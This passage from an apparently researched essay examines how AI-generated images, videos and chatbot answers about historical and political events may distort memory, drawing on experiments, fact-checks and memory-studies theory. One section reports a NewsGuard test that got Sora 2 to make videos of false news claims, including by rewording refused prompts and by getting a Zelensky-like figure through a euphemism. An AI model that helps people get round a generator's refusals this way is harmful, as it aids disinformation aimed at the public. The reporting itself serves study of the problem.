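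None of these posts went viral. The median post had 115 likes and four comments, and the most popular had 2,307 likes. Possin thinks the number of posts matters more than the reach of any one. He also says some of the 60 accounts may be bots that react to each other's posts, in which case these figures overstate the human audience. The sample wasn't random, because he started by searching for Neuengamme, added posts that Facebook suggested and avoided taking too many from one account.

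The memorials' letter said that AI images trivialise the Holocaust, but Possin concludes that they mostly romanticise it, with hopeful stories of solidarity and rescue. These stories are hard to debunk because some prisoners did share bread, and soldiers did liberate camps. A fact-checker can prove that a picture is fake, but not that no such scene ever took place. The images distort how common such scenes were. A person who knew the camps only from these posts would think that prisoners were comforted far more often than they were killed.

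The captions add to the effect. Half were longer than about 100 words, and 82% of posts named a real place. Possin found identical captions under different pictures in a few cases, so someone could read the same story twice with what seemed to be new evidence each time. This kind of varied repetition produced the most errors in Mitchell and Zaragoza's burglary experiment.

### Animated pilots and the flag on Iwo Jima

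A far larger audience has watched AI-made videos of Japan's kamikaze pilots. Tokyo Weekender describes how their makers colour and animate real black-and-white photographs so that the pilots turn to each other, smile and laugh. The broadcaster NHK found that these videos had drawn more than 100 million views in two years. It also found probably invented wills attributed to the pilots, and videos that confused the kamikaze with the crews of Japan's human torpedoes.

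These videos show real men but invent their behaviour, which is what the historical dispute is about. The Japanese have argued for eighty years over whether the pilots were patriots or victims. In a documentary broadcast in August 2026, one former pilot described his assignment as an order, yet said he had not questioned it at the time and did not remember being afraid. Viewers get a much simpler answer from a clip of handsome young men laughing together. Nobody can refute the clip by checking the original photograph, because the photograph doesn't show what happened a second later. In the comments, viewers thank the pilots for protecting the Japan they live in today.

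*Fact check* (2026), by the German international broadcaster DW, examined several other videos but gave no view counts. One clip on X was supposedly surveillance footage of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, but its on-screen caption misspelled "moment". People can now generate the kind of footage that participants in the El Al study mistakenly thought they had seen.

DW also looked at a YouTube channel billed as a source of "patriotic stories" about America. One of its videos, made with Google's Veo generator, is based on Joe Rosenthal's 1945 photograph of US troops raising the flag on Iwo Jima. The camera moves in on the men until their faces are visible. DW wrongly says that no genuine film of the moment exists; Bill Genaust, a Marine cameraman standing near Rosenthal, filmed it in colour. The AI video fills in faces that neither the film nor the photograph shows clearly. Historians struggled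 to identify the men, and the Marine Corps had to correct its list of those in the picture in 2016 and again in 2019.

### Why generated history looks familiar

Roland Meyer, a media researcher in Zurich, argues that such scenes convince viewers because they resemble images viewers grew up with. A generator learns recurring patterns from historical photographs, but also from paintings, feature films and video games. When a user asks for a camp in 1945, it produces a picture that fits those patterns, whether they come from documents or from Hollywood. The result shows how people commonly imagine the period. DIZH's *AI-generated history videos*, his institute's summary of his interview with Der Spiegel, adds that the most obvious patterns are often stereotypes. Meyer says that many right-wing political actors use such pictures to promise the return of a past that never existed.

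Painters and film directors also rely on conventions, as Eisenstein did. DW argues that a director consciously decides how to portray the past, whereas an AI model does not understand the historical context. The user may have decided only what to write in a one-line prompt.

The argument matters most for events that nobody recorded, because a model can learn about them only from later depictions or from pictures of similar events. Most familiar images of the storming of the Winter Palace, for example, come from the 1920 performance or from Eisenstein's film. If Meyer is right, a generator asked to depict that night will probably show a mass charge across the square, and each new picture will make this invented version more common online. Meyer told DW that AI seems to fill gaps in the historical record, which he called "a deceptive promise". The historian Jürgen Zimmerer told DW that each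 visualisation of a scene excludes other, equally possible interpretations.

Possin found striped clothing in 81 posts and barbed wire in 69, which fits this argument. But he did not compare the posts with genuine photographs, many of which also show barbed wire, and the people who wrote the prompts may have asked for it. Some clichés were also rarer than he expected. Only six posts showed the slogan "Arbeit macht frei", which stood over the gates of several camps. A better test would give several generators the same neutral prompt hundreds of times and compare the results with an archive.

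Meyer's argument also implies that a picture assembled from what people already expect may feel familiar the first time they see it. That would make generated history easier to mistake for a documentary they remember, although the studies described here have not tested this.

### Campaign ads and other scenes of current politics

People will remember today's politics partly through the images circulating now, some of which are synthetic. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads. Spending rose quickly during the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted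 164 ads by early September, and by 11 October the group had found 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending.

These totals include much that is not a synthetic reenactment. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, while others used it to imitate a candidate. For example, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave.

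Republicans also used AI to show their opponents alongside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). These ads resemble Slate's altered photograph of Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. A meeting between two Democrats is more plausible than that handshake, and viewers may see an ad many times. But a viewer who knows that an ad comes from the other side has a reason to distrust it that Slate's readers lacked.

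Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that ads may influence voters who recognise them as AI-generated. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear during the campaign whether the ads would bring out voters.

Officials have also posted fakes outside election campaigns. The White House posted one of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, and a member of the European Parliament shared one of Maduro. RMIT reports that Fox News had to correct a story after its reporters mistook Sora videos for footage of real people complaining about welfare cuts.

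*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. The fact-checked content had been seen tens of millions of times, and 71 of the items were about politics. The most common political format was a video of a prominent figure announcing a policy that did not exist. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, so the sample may include some fakes made without it.

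Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people had believed the claim. This is a sensible way to decide what is urgent, but their eight categories of harm do not include distorted memory. If deepfakes have a sleeper effect, a clip that viewers disbelieve today could still mislead them in two years.

### Testing what the generators will make

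In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested how readily Sora 2 would produce videos of false news claims. They took the 20 most recent claims from the database of their employer, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They left out six about named officials because Sora's rules did not allow videos of public figures. They entered each claim as a plain statement, such as "Pro-Russian Ukrainians derailing a train carrying Western aid in Ukraine". If Sora rejected a prompt, they tried up to two other wordings.

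Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Each video typically took less than five minutes to make. Most looked like news broadcasts with a presenter. Others showed the supposed event itself, such as a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Sora made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

The 80% figure measures what a persistent user could get from Sora in October 2025, not how often people made political fakes. It also provides little evidence about fakes of well-known politicians, which the test mostly left out. The analysts did get a video of a man resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but the same prompt failed on several accounts a few days later.

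Sora's refusals had no obvious logic. It would not show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-wing protesters, yet three Sora videos that went viral that month supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa supporters. The videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok even though Sora's watermark was visible.

The study of wartime atrocities by Makhortykh and colleagues tested chatbots, which produce text rather than pictures. Text is also relevant here because Possin thinks AI wrote nearly all the captions he collected. In September 2023, Makhortykh's team asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. They asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with accounts by Western and Ukrainian historians.

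Even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed with the historians only about half the time. For Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, the figure was around 30% or lower. Accuracy was higher on general questions about the Holocaust, at about 70% for Bard and ChatGPT in English. It usually fell for less famous episodes, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. When asked in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians, ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material, and the chatbots' inventions included quotations from witnesses who never existed.

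Bing Chat's moral tone also varied by language. It included moral judgements in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians, and in none of its English answers to the same questions. Two people asking in different languages could therefore get different facts and a different sense of how much those facts mattered.

These chatbots are now three years old, and the researchers asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The drop in accuracy for lesser-known events is more likely to persist, because models have less to learn from about those events, which is also the cause of the problem Meyer describes. But Makhortykh and colleagues note that the chatbots they tested produced conflicting versions of the past, whereas earlier research found that image generators make pictures of the recent past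 look more alike.

### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes also help people deny what genuine recordings show, because the more fakes the public knows about, the easier it is to dismiss a real recording as one of them. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. RMIT gives two examples that predate Sora 2. Tesla's lawyers tried to cast doubt on genuine videos of its chief executive making exaggerated claims, and an Australian politician tried to discredit footage of himself snorting a white substance.

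Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. The false denials raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

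These results are good news for anyone who relies on recordings as evidence, but they date from 2024, before most people had seen AI videos as realistic as Sora's. If people now trust video less, the same denials may work better. The experiments also measured support for politicians rather than memory. A successful denial might lead people to leave a real event out of their account of the past, which is a different error from adding a false one.

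Emmanuel Macron's remarks about the French riots of October 2026 don't clearly belong under this heading, though they are sometimes discussed there. The French president said that AI-generated images had shown scenes that never happened in France, and he accused foreign leaders of repeating such content. He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

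Macron was at least partly right about the fakes. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites reporting by Le Monde on pictures allegedly made with AI, including one of a protester in a Pink Panther costume, alongside genuine footage of violence and looting. There is no evidence that Macron dismissed a real recording. But because he named no particular image, anyone who dislikes what a genuine video shows can claim he meant that one.

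The German memorials worry about a similar effect on older evidence. Their letter says users increasingly question authentic historical documents, but it gives no figures.

### Uses in teaching and commemoration

The memorials acknowledge in their letter that AI can be useful in historical and political education. At Pompeii, archaeologists have used it to reconstruct the appearance of someone who died in the eruption of AD 79. They based the picture on what they had excavated and present it as a scientific reconstruction. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that AI could help researchers and the public interpret historical material, and that it could give a voice to genocide victims who died without leaving testimony. The second use seems much riskier, because someone would have to invent the victims' words.

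The film experiments partly support the educational case, since clips that agreed with a text helped students remember it. A teacher could now generate a short scene of a strike or council meeting that was never filmed, for a fraction of what a director would spend. But inaccurate clips caused errors, so someone who knows the history still has to check the scene.

The problem with the kamikaze videos is that they leave out Japan's war of aggression and the people the pilots killed. But humanising men long known only as "kamikaze" can itself correct a distortion, as Tokyo Weekender points out.

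Even a careful reconstruction can lose its context once people copy it, as the photograph of the 1920 performance at the Winter Palace did.

### Views, comments and memories

A hundred million views of kamikaze videos could come from a hundred million people or from a much smaller group of enthusiasts. Either way, the count does not measure what viewers believed about the pilots before they watched. Comments are not much better evidence, because the people who write them are a small and unusual part of the audience. A comment that a video made someone cry describes an emotional reaction, so it does not show what that viewer remembers about the history.

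People who work at memorials are convinced that the fakes have an effect. One of them, Iris Groschek, said that AI images have "very concrete consequences for how people perceive the Nazi era", according to CBS News. She may be right, but visitors' families, schools and political surroundings also influence them, and memorial staff can't separate these influences by talking to visitors.

The closest thing to a report of a false memory comes from Requarth's essay. Andrew Deutsch, who works in animation, made a Sora video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he had a faint sense of remembering the climb. He knew it had never happened, so this was at most a non-believed memory, and it was about his own life rather than a public event. Loftus told Requarth that genuine pictures had a similar effect on her.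 Her family's house burned down when she was in high school, and she now remembers only what a magazine's photographs showed of the fire.

It would be easier to find out whether fakes are displacing authentic documents, as Meyer fears. Makhortykh, in *Das mnemonische Paradoxon*, writes that there has never been so much high-quality information about genocides, but that the flood of misleading content makes it increasingly hard to get that information to an audience. A researcher could record how many of the first hundred image results for "Neuengamme" are genuine and repeat the search every year.

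Effects on memory are harder to study because people choose what they watch. Subscribers to a patriotic history channel probably already had patriotic views of history, so comparing them with non-subscribers would exaggerate the channel's influence. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after a set of clips spread, and ask where they had seen each scene. They can no longer do this for the Maduro capture because the fakes were online within hours.

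## How individual errors could become shared memory: group experiments and a simple model

Nearly all the results so far concern individuals. If 40% of viewers misremember a protest, they may each misremember it differently, forget the error within a month or never mention it to anyone. Collective memory of the protest changes only if many people make the same error, keep it, and repeat it to others who don't know it is wrong. To outlast them, the error must also enter the sources later generations use, such as textbooks and archives. Psychologists have tested some of these steps in the laboratory, usually with word lists and invented stories rather than political events.

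### Catching an error from someone else

Psychologists call the spread of a false memory from one person to another *social contagion*. In the experiment that introduced the method, a participant and a confederate of the researchers looked at six household scenes, such as a kitchen, for 15 or 60 seconds each. They then recalled objects from the scenes together, and the confederate sometimes named things that had not been there. When participants later recalled the scenes alone, they included more of these objects than people who had heard no such suggestion. They picked up more errors if they had seen the scenes for only 15 seconds, or if the suggested object suited the scene. For example, a toaster in the kitchen spread more easily than oven mitts. Both conditions are common in news, because people often only glance at it and forgers try to make their fakes plausible.

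In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), the effect persisted even when researchers warned participants that their partner's answers might give them false memories, and when the final test asked about the source of each item. A similar warning may not have protected the colleague to whom Ana described the kneeling women. But participants had little reason to distrust a partner who had just looked at the same kitchen, whereas people who talk about politics often distrust each other.

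Groups can also weed out errors. In *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists*, groups that recalled word lists together produced 15% of a set of words that people were likely to recall by mistake, compared with 35% for the pooled answers of people who had worked alone. However, in *Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory*, Arima, Yukihiro and Hattori (2018) found that working as a group increased false recognition in two experiments with 121 and 119 people. Part of the disagreement may come from how errors were counted, because pooling the answers of people who worked alone also pools their mistakes.

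Groups recall more false words when members take turns than when they speak whenever they like, presumably because taking turns leaves less room to object. Yet members of both kinds of group later recall extra false words when alone. Similarly, on social media, people can object in a group chat but not under a post with the comments turned off.

### What speakers leave out

Conversation also affects what people forget. In *Silence Is Not Golden*, Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007) had pairs of people study the same material, then had one person recall part of it while the other listened. Listeners had more trouble remembering details the speaker left out of a partly recalled episode than details from an episode nobody had mentioned. For example, if the speaker mentioned the hot dogs in a story's Coney Island episode but not the roller coaster, the listener had more trouble remembering the roller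 coaster.

The likely reason is that listeners silently recall the story along with the speaker and so rehearse the same parts. The effect appeared when listeners checked the speaker's accuracy, but not when they judged how fluently the speaker talked.

Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009), in *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation*, tried this with memories of 11 September 2001. They asked 22 people who had lived in or near New York to tell each other in pairs how they had spent that day. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, listeners were slower to recognise unmentioned details of their own day if those details were related to something their partner had mentioned (d = 0.52). They did not make significantly more errors, so "forgetting" here means slower access to a memory that was still there.

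If the same thing happens with a fake, the fake could distort memory without anyone believing anything false. Ana tells her colleague about the kneeling women and leaves out the frightened people in the television interviews. He may then find it harder to remember the frightened people he saw himself. One conversation probably does little, but people may have dozens about a major event.

### Convergence in groups of ten

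*Mnemonic convergence in social networks* (Coman, Momennejad and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 14 groups of ten people, rather than pairs. Participants read about four fictional Peace Corps volunteers, such as Rachel, who worked on environmental protection in South America. They typed what they remembered, had short computer chats with three other members of their group, and then typed what they remembered again (Princeton University, *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories*, 2016). *Mnemonic convergence*, the degree of overlap between the members' memories, rose after the chats because people came to remember the same details and forget the same ones.

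Memories converged more in groups whose contacts were spread across all ten people than in groups made up of two halves that talked mostly among themselves, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology*. Scientific American's *The Shared Past That Wasn’t* reports that the separate halves generally settled on different "facts" about the volunteers. Democrats and Republicans similarly remember the Capitol riot differently, although they also follow different news. Nobody had planted a false detail in the ten-person groups, and convergence measures agreement, not accuracy, so two halves could have disagreed while remembering only true things.

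The order of conversations may also matter. In *Bridge ties bind collective memories*, researchers had some groups start with conversations between clusters and others with conversations within them. Convergence rose by 0.22 when groups started between clusters and by 0.18 when they started within them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

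Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues (2025), in *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories*, used a similar design to study errors. Their 170 participants, in 17 groups of ten, studied ten lists of words, each related to a word missing from the list. People who read *wind*, *breathe* and *fresh*, for example, tend to remember *air* as well. After three five-minute chats, participants recalled more of the studied words and more of the missing ones. The number of unrelated wrong words stayed about the same, so the chats seem to have amplified errors that people were already inclined to make. Agreement grew more for the studied words than for the missing ones, although there were ten times as many studied words to agree on.

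Valle and colleagues conclude that tightly clustered groups protect true memories and that widely connected groups produce more false ones. They suggest spreading information within distinct communities instead of broadcasting it. The evidence is thin for both the conclusion and the recommendation. The two differences in recall were statistically marginal (p = 0.053 and p = 0.056), and the Peace Corps experiment had found more convergence in widely connected groups than in clustered ones.

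A fake often starts with a few people, so it matters how far one person's memory can spread. Enz and Coman (2020), in *Propagation of Health Information in Networked Communities*, tracked how what a few "seed" members recalled spread through chains of chats, and found that the seeds had minimal influence on the group's memory. *Memory's Malleability*, a review, cites earlier work in which such influences grew stronger as they passed from person to person. Coman, Kolling and colleagues (2012), in *Mnemonic convergence*, found that a public figure's influence on memory spread through conversations between people with similar attitudes, but not between people with different ones. An ordinary member of a group may have little influence and a politician with a following may have more, but these experiments differ too much to settle it.

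### Shared errors without any conversation

People can also make the same error without ever discussing it, because they saw the same false thing. This is probably the most important way a viral clip leads to shared errors.

In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain are altered*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed people in a brain scanner eight events as series of pictures and had them recall the events aloud. The participants then read what they believed were other witnesses' accounts, which contained false details, and recalled the events again. Reading the accounts made people more likely to share a false memory of the same detail. True memories were still far more common. Among people who had seen the same version of an event, the researchers counted 3,492 pairings in which both had kept a true detail and 313 in which both had taken up a false one.

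People share the error only because they encountered the same false account. If the audience for the Maduro capture had split among a hundred different fakes, it might have made a hundred different errors, none of which would have become the common story.

Some shared errors have no obvious outside source. The *Mandela effect* is named after the many people who remember Nelson Mandela dying in a South African prison, though he was released in 1990 and later became president. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) looked for the same effect by showing 100 adults three versions each of 40 logos and cartoon characters and asking which was correct. For seven of the 40, people chose one particular wrong version more often than the right one, such as Mr. Monopoly with a monocle, which he has never had.

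The result is reliable. Transparent Replications' *Report #8* found a statistical error in the original analysis, and correcting it left six of the seven images significant. When the replicators repeated the test with 389 new people, all seven images showed the effect, as did an eighth.

It is less clear why people make the same mistake. A second experiment, with 60 adults, found no difference in how people looked at these images. Cosmos' *Probing false memories* reports that the researchers then collected the top 100 Google Image results for each of the seven images to check whether people might have seen wrong versions before. They found no clear difference in what people normally see that would explain the errors.

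Logos are very different from political history, and participants had to choose one of the three versions even if they didn't know. Still, the finding makes Meyer's argument about generators more worrying. If many people already expect the same wrong detail, and a generator draws what people expect, it can give them a picture showing that detail.

### Theories of AI and collective memory

Memory studies is the academic field that examines how societies remember. Its scholars who write about AI are usually more interested in collective memory in Olick's sense, and in archives and platforms, than in what a particular person recalls.

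Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, makes the boldest claims. In *The new reality of memory*, he argues that AI produces "a past that never existed". Normally, a person perceives an event, stores something about it and retrieves it later. An AI model instead assembles a scene from patterns in a huge amount of data, so nobody ever perceived what it shows. He calls the result a "third way of memory", partly human and partly machine. In *Synthetic Memory* (2025), he adds that people are losing their role in making memory and that forgetting is coming to an end.

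Hoskins is right that a fully generated scene has no original to go back to. But this matters much less once somebody watches it, because Ana perceived and stored the clip of the kneeling woman just as she did the television report. Images of a past that never existed also predate AI. The photograph of the 1920 performance showed Soviet readers a charge across the square that nobody had seen in 1917. The end of forgetting is the least convincing part of Hoskins's argument. People can still forget what is in a complete archive, and in the experiments on silences even a short conversation made some memories harder to recall.

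Others make more modest claims. Kansteiner (2022), in *Digital Doping for Historians*, wrote before the release of ChatGPT that machine learning was already helping to make images and stories about the past in popular culture, and had probably reached history classrooms. Makhortykh, whose chatbot tests were discussed earlier, seems right to argue that theories of collective memory centre on people and give too little attention to the machines that now select and produce accounts of the past.

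However, on an older view that goes back to Halbwachs, groups keep a memory alive. A generator can produce a picture of a battle, but it can't make schools teach that version or families repeat it. *Is Artificial Intelligence the Future of Collective Memory?*, a special issue of the journal Memory Studies Review, leaves its title question open and points to research on the social limits of AI memory. On the older view, archives, schools and rival witnesses limit errors because people with other evidence can challenge a false account.

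The researcher Burzlaff compared Holocaust testimonies that survivors recorded in 1995 with ChatGPT's summaries of them. He found that ChatGPT had left out how a mother cut her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood. He concludes that human historians remain indispensable, according to the journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis. He could find the omission only by going back to the archived testimony, which most people who ask a chatbot about the Holocaust won't do.

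The checks also need to be independent of one another. For the Winter Palace, they failed for decades because the state that commissioned the spectacle also controlled the history books. Today the problem is more often that people don't reach the archive. According to an article in Politik & Kultur, a German newspaper on cultural policy, search engines do not necessarily put museums and memorials first when someone asks about a genocide. These institutions compete with sites that are better at search optimisation. In her book *Artificial Historians*, the historian Marnie Hughes-Warrington argues, according to Taylor & Francis, that AI systems are already creating the archives of the future without showing how they select and weigh their sources.

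### From posts to search results, archives and training data

An archive that accepts a fake spreads an error it could otherwise help correct. This could happen in a loop. Somebody posts a generated picture of a historical event, and a news site or picture agency copies it. A search engine then lists the copies, and a teacher or blogger who needs an illustration reuses one. Later a technology company collects all these copies as training data, and its next generator learns to depict the event the same way.

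There are documented cases of the early steps. Several online outlets ran the picture of Maduro between two agents as a real photograph. In September 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that the top Google image result for "tank man" was an AI-made selfie of the man in front of the tanks in Beijing. The image had come from a Reddit forum for AI pictures. Two months later the Australian news site Crikey found that Adobe was selling AI-made pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas in its stock library. Adobe had marked them as AI-generated, but some websites used them without saying so.

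Each copy makes the origin harder to find. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, calls this *information laundering* and gives an example from the Cold War. In 1983 Soviet agents planted a story in an Indian newspaper that the US army had created AIDS in a laboratory. Newspapers in Africa and South America repeated it, two East German biologists published supposed proof in 1986, and a CBS broadcast mentioned it in 1987. By then an American viewer had little chance of tracing it to Soviet intelligence. A whole public can lose track of a story's source much as Ana does when she remembers the woman but not the account that posted her.

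The evidence for the last step, from training data back to new pictures, is more theoretical. Hoskins relies on research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about improbable events. If this applied to history, generators would drop whatever rarely appears in the pictures they are trained on. Forced labour appeared in only 10 of Possin's 100 posts about concentration camps, so a generator trained on such posts might show it even less often.

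But those experiments did not involve historical scenes, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse when the original data stayed in the training set alongside the generated data. Genuine photographs of the camps are still online, and companies can filter what they collect. To demonstrate the whole loop, somebody would have to follow a particular fake from a post into a training set and then find its traces in a later model's pictures. That is difficult for outsiders, because companies rarely publish their training data.

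### A worked estimate

A simple calculation helps show which of these unknowns matter most. Suppose one fake clip of a political event circulates in a country of 100 million people.

share affected = exposure × excess false-memory rate × persistence × (1 − correction reach × correction success)

*Exposure* is the share of the population who see the clip. The *excess false-memory rate* is the share of those viewers who misremember the event only because of the clip. *Persistence* is the share of these people who would still misremember it later, say after a year, if nobody corrected them. *Correction reach* is the share of them who hear that the clip was fake, and *correction success* is the share of those who then give up the false memory.

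With 0.10, 0.08, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the sum is:

0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.00316

So 10 million people see the clip, 800,000 of them form a false memory, and 400,000 of those would keep it without a correction. Corrections reach 120,000 of the 400,000 and work for 84,000. That leaves 316,000 people with the false memory, or about 0.3% of the population. An opinion poll of 1,000 people would typically include three of them, too few to tell apart from people who ticked the wrong box.

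Only the 0.08 comes from an experiment. It is the gap between deepfakes (14%) and text (6%) in Murphy and colleagues' study of Irish politicians. The other four numbers are illustrative. Changing one at a time gives very different results:

| Change | People affected |
|---|---|
| None | 316,000 |
| Excess rate of 0.01 | 39,500 |
| Excess rate of 0.14 | 553,000 |
| Persistence of 0.05 | 31,600 |
| Persistence of 1 | 632,000 |
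| Nobody hears a correction | 400,000 |
| Corrections reach 90% | 148,000 |

The excess rate depends on what people would have remembered without the fake. The 0.08 is what a deepfake adds when people would otherwise have read the same false story. In the larger Irish experiment, that difference was only 0.01. If people would otherwise never have encountered the story, the right comparison is with people who saw no fake at all. Some of them would also say they remembered it, so 0.14 is the most that study could support for its ordinary deepfakes.

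Persistence is even less certain, because the deepfake studies told participants the truth before testing them again. The closest figure comes from the study with the robbery video and the agreeable chatbot, where the gap between the misled group and the control group was 25.6 percentage points immediately and 16.4 a week later, so about 64% of it remained. A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for a few weeks, but nobody knows whether the value after five years is 0.4 or 0.01.

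The formula also assumes that people see one clip once. If someone sees ten different fakes of the same invented event, and each has an independent 8% chance of creating the false memory, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Replacing 0.08 with 0.57 raises the result to 2.2 million people. The real figure is probably lower, since a person who resists the first nine fakes is likely to resist the tenth. Ten fakes of ten different events might leave just as many people with a false memory, but the memories would be of different events.

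Retelling could affect the total more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose each person with a lasting false memory passes it on to an average of *R* others, who pass it on at the same rate. The total is then 316,000 × (1 + *R* + *R*² + ...), which equals 316,000 ÷ (1 − *R*) if *R* is below 1. An *R* of 0.5 doubles the number to 632,000, and an *R* of 0.9 brings it to 3.2 million. If *R* is 1 or more, the error keeps spreading until too few people are left who will accept it. The household-scene experiments suggest *R* is above zero, and Enz and Coman's seeds suggest it is often small, but neither gives a value for a political event.

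*R* also won't be the same everywhere. The 316,000 people are probably not spread evenly across the country, because the clip will have reached some communities more than others and, if partisan fit matters, will have convinced one side more than the other. In a town or a party where one person in ten remembers the event that way, somebody who repeats the story is much more likely to hear "yes, I saw that too" than an objection.

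## Labels and warnings shown with the item

A *label* is a notice shown with an item that says AI made or altered it. A *warning* is shown beforehand and says that one or more of the items people are about to see may be false. Platforms and lawmakers rely heavily on both, and the EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. If Ana had seen "AI-generated" under the clip of the kneeling woman, she might have scrolled on without believing it. Few experiments have come close to showing whether the label would also have kept the woman out of her memory of how Venezuelans reacted.

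### Protesters added to a torch relay and a royal wedding

The most direct test predates AI image generators. In *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, Robert Nash used the design of the Rome protest study and added a doctored photograph that viewers could recognise as fake. In his first experiment, 203 British adults saw a photograph of the UK torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. One group saw the genuine picture of a runner passing cheering crowds. A second saw a version in which a graphic artist had added riot police and anti-Olympic placards and made the runner look worried. A third saw the doctored version with a prominent text box in one corner that read "Note: This image has been Photoshopped". Participants then estimated, without the picture in front of them, how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest.

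Two more experiments, with 174 and 217 people, used the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. This time the third group saw a deliberately badly edited image with no written note. Some of the added figures were the wrong size or colour, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

These are the median estimates of protesters per thousand spectators:

| Experiment | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Fake with disclaimer or crude editing |
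|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, first experiment | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, second experiment | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The last row obscures a difference because many people gave round numbers. The average estimate in that experiment was 29 for the genuine picture, 60 for the crude fake and 78 for the convincing one. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the paper's table is clear.

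Nash pooled the three experiments and found that, compared with the genuine photographs, convincing fakes raised the estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious fakes by 0.50. The difference of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.40, so he concludes that making a fake obvious did not reliably reduce its effect.

That is correct, but the disclaimer may still have reduced the effect. The best estimate is that obviousness reduced it by more than a quarter, though the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of more than half. In the torch experiment, the only one with a written label, the effect was 0.82 without the disclaimer and 0.48 with it.

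Both kinds of fake also raised estimates of how many people the police had arrested. Most other answers hardly changed. Unlike the Italians who saw riot police in Rome, Nash's participants were no less willing to attend a similar event.

Some people may have missed or misread the disclaimer, although 27 of the 32 other volunteers Nash showed it to could repeat the gist. "Photoshopped" might also suggest only a minor change, such as brighter colours, as "AI-enhanced" might have in the study of AI-edited photographs. The wedding experiments partly address this objection, since a motorcycle without a front wheel is clearly more than a colour adjustment.

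### Why a known fake can still work

Nash suggests two explanations. Pictures of police and placards may make the idea of unrest feel familiar, much as ordinary photographs did for the false headlines in New Zealand. The added protesters may also remind viewers of real protests they have seen elsewhere, and viewers may then attach their mental images of those protests to the torch relay. Newspapers had speculated about protests before both events, so some participants may have imagined them before seeing the pictures.

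A disclaimer does little to prevent source-monitoring errors, in which viewers mistake the source of a memory. A viewer can know exactly where a picture came from and still misjudge why the idea of protesters feels familiar.

The results may also have a more ordinary explanation, as in the Rome study. Participants who didn't know how many protesters lined the route may have based their estimates on the picture. Nash didn't ask whether anyone remembered seeing protesters, so his results show changed beliefs rather than false memories. Participants were probably not just playing along, because in the last experiment he asked them what they thought the study was about and excluded the five who might have guessed.

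All of them answered moments after seeing the picture, so the experiments could not test for a sleeper effect.

### Remembering the label

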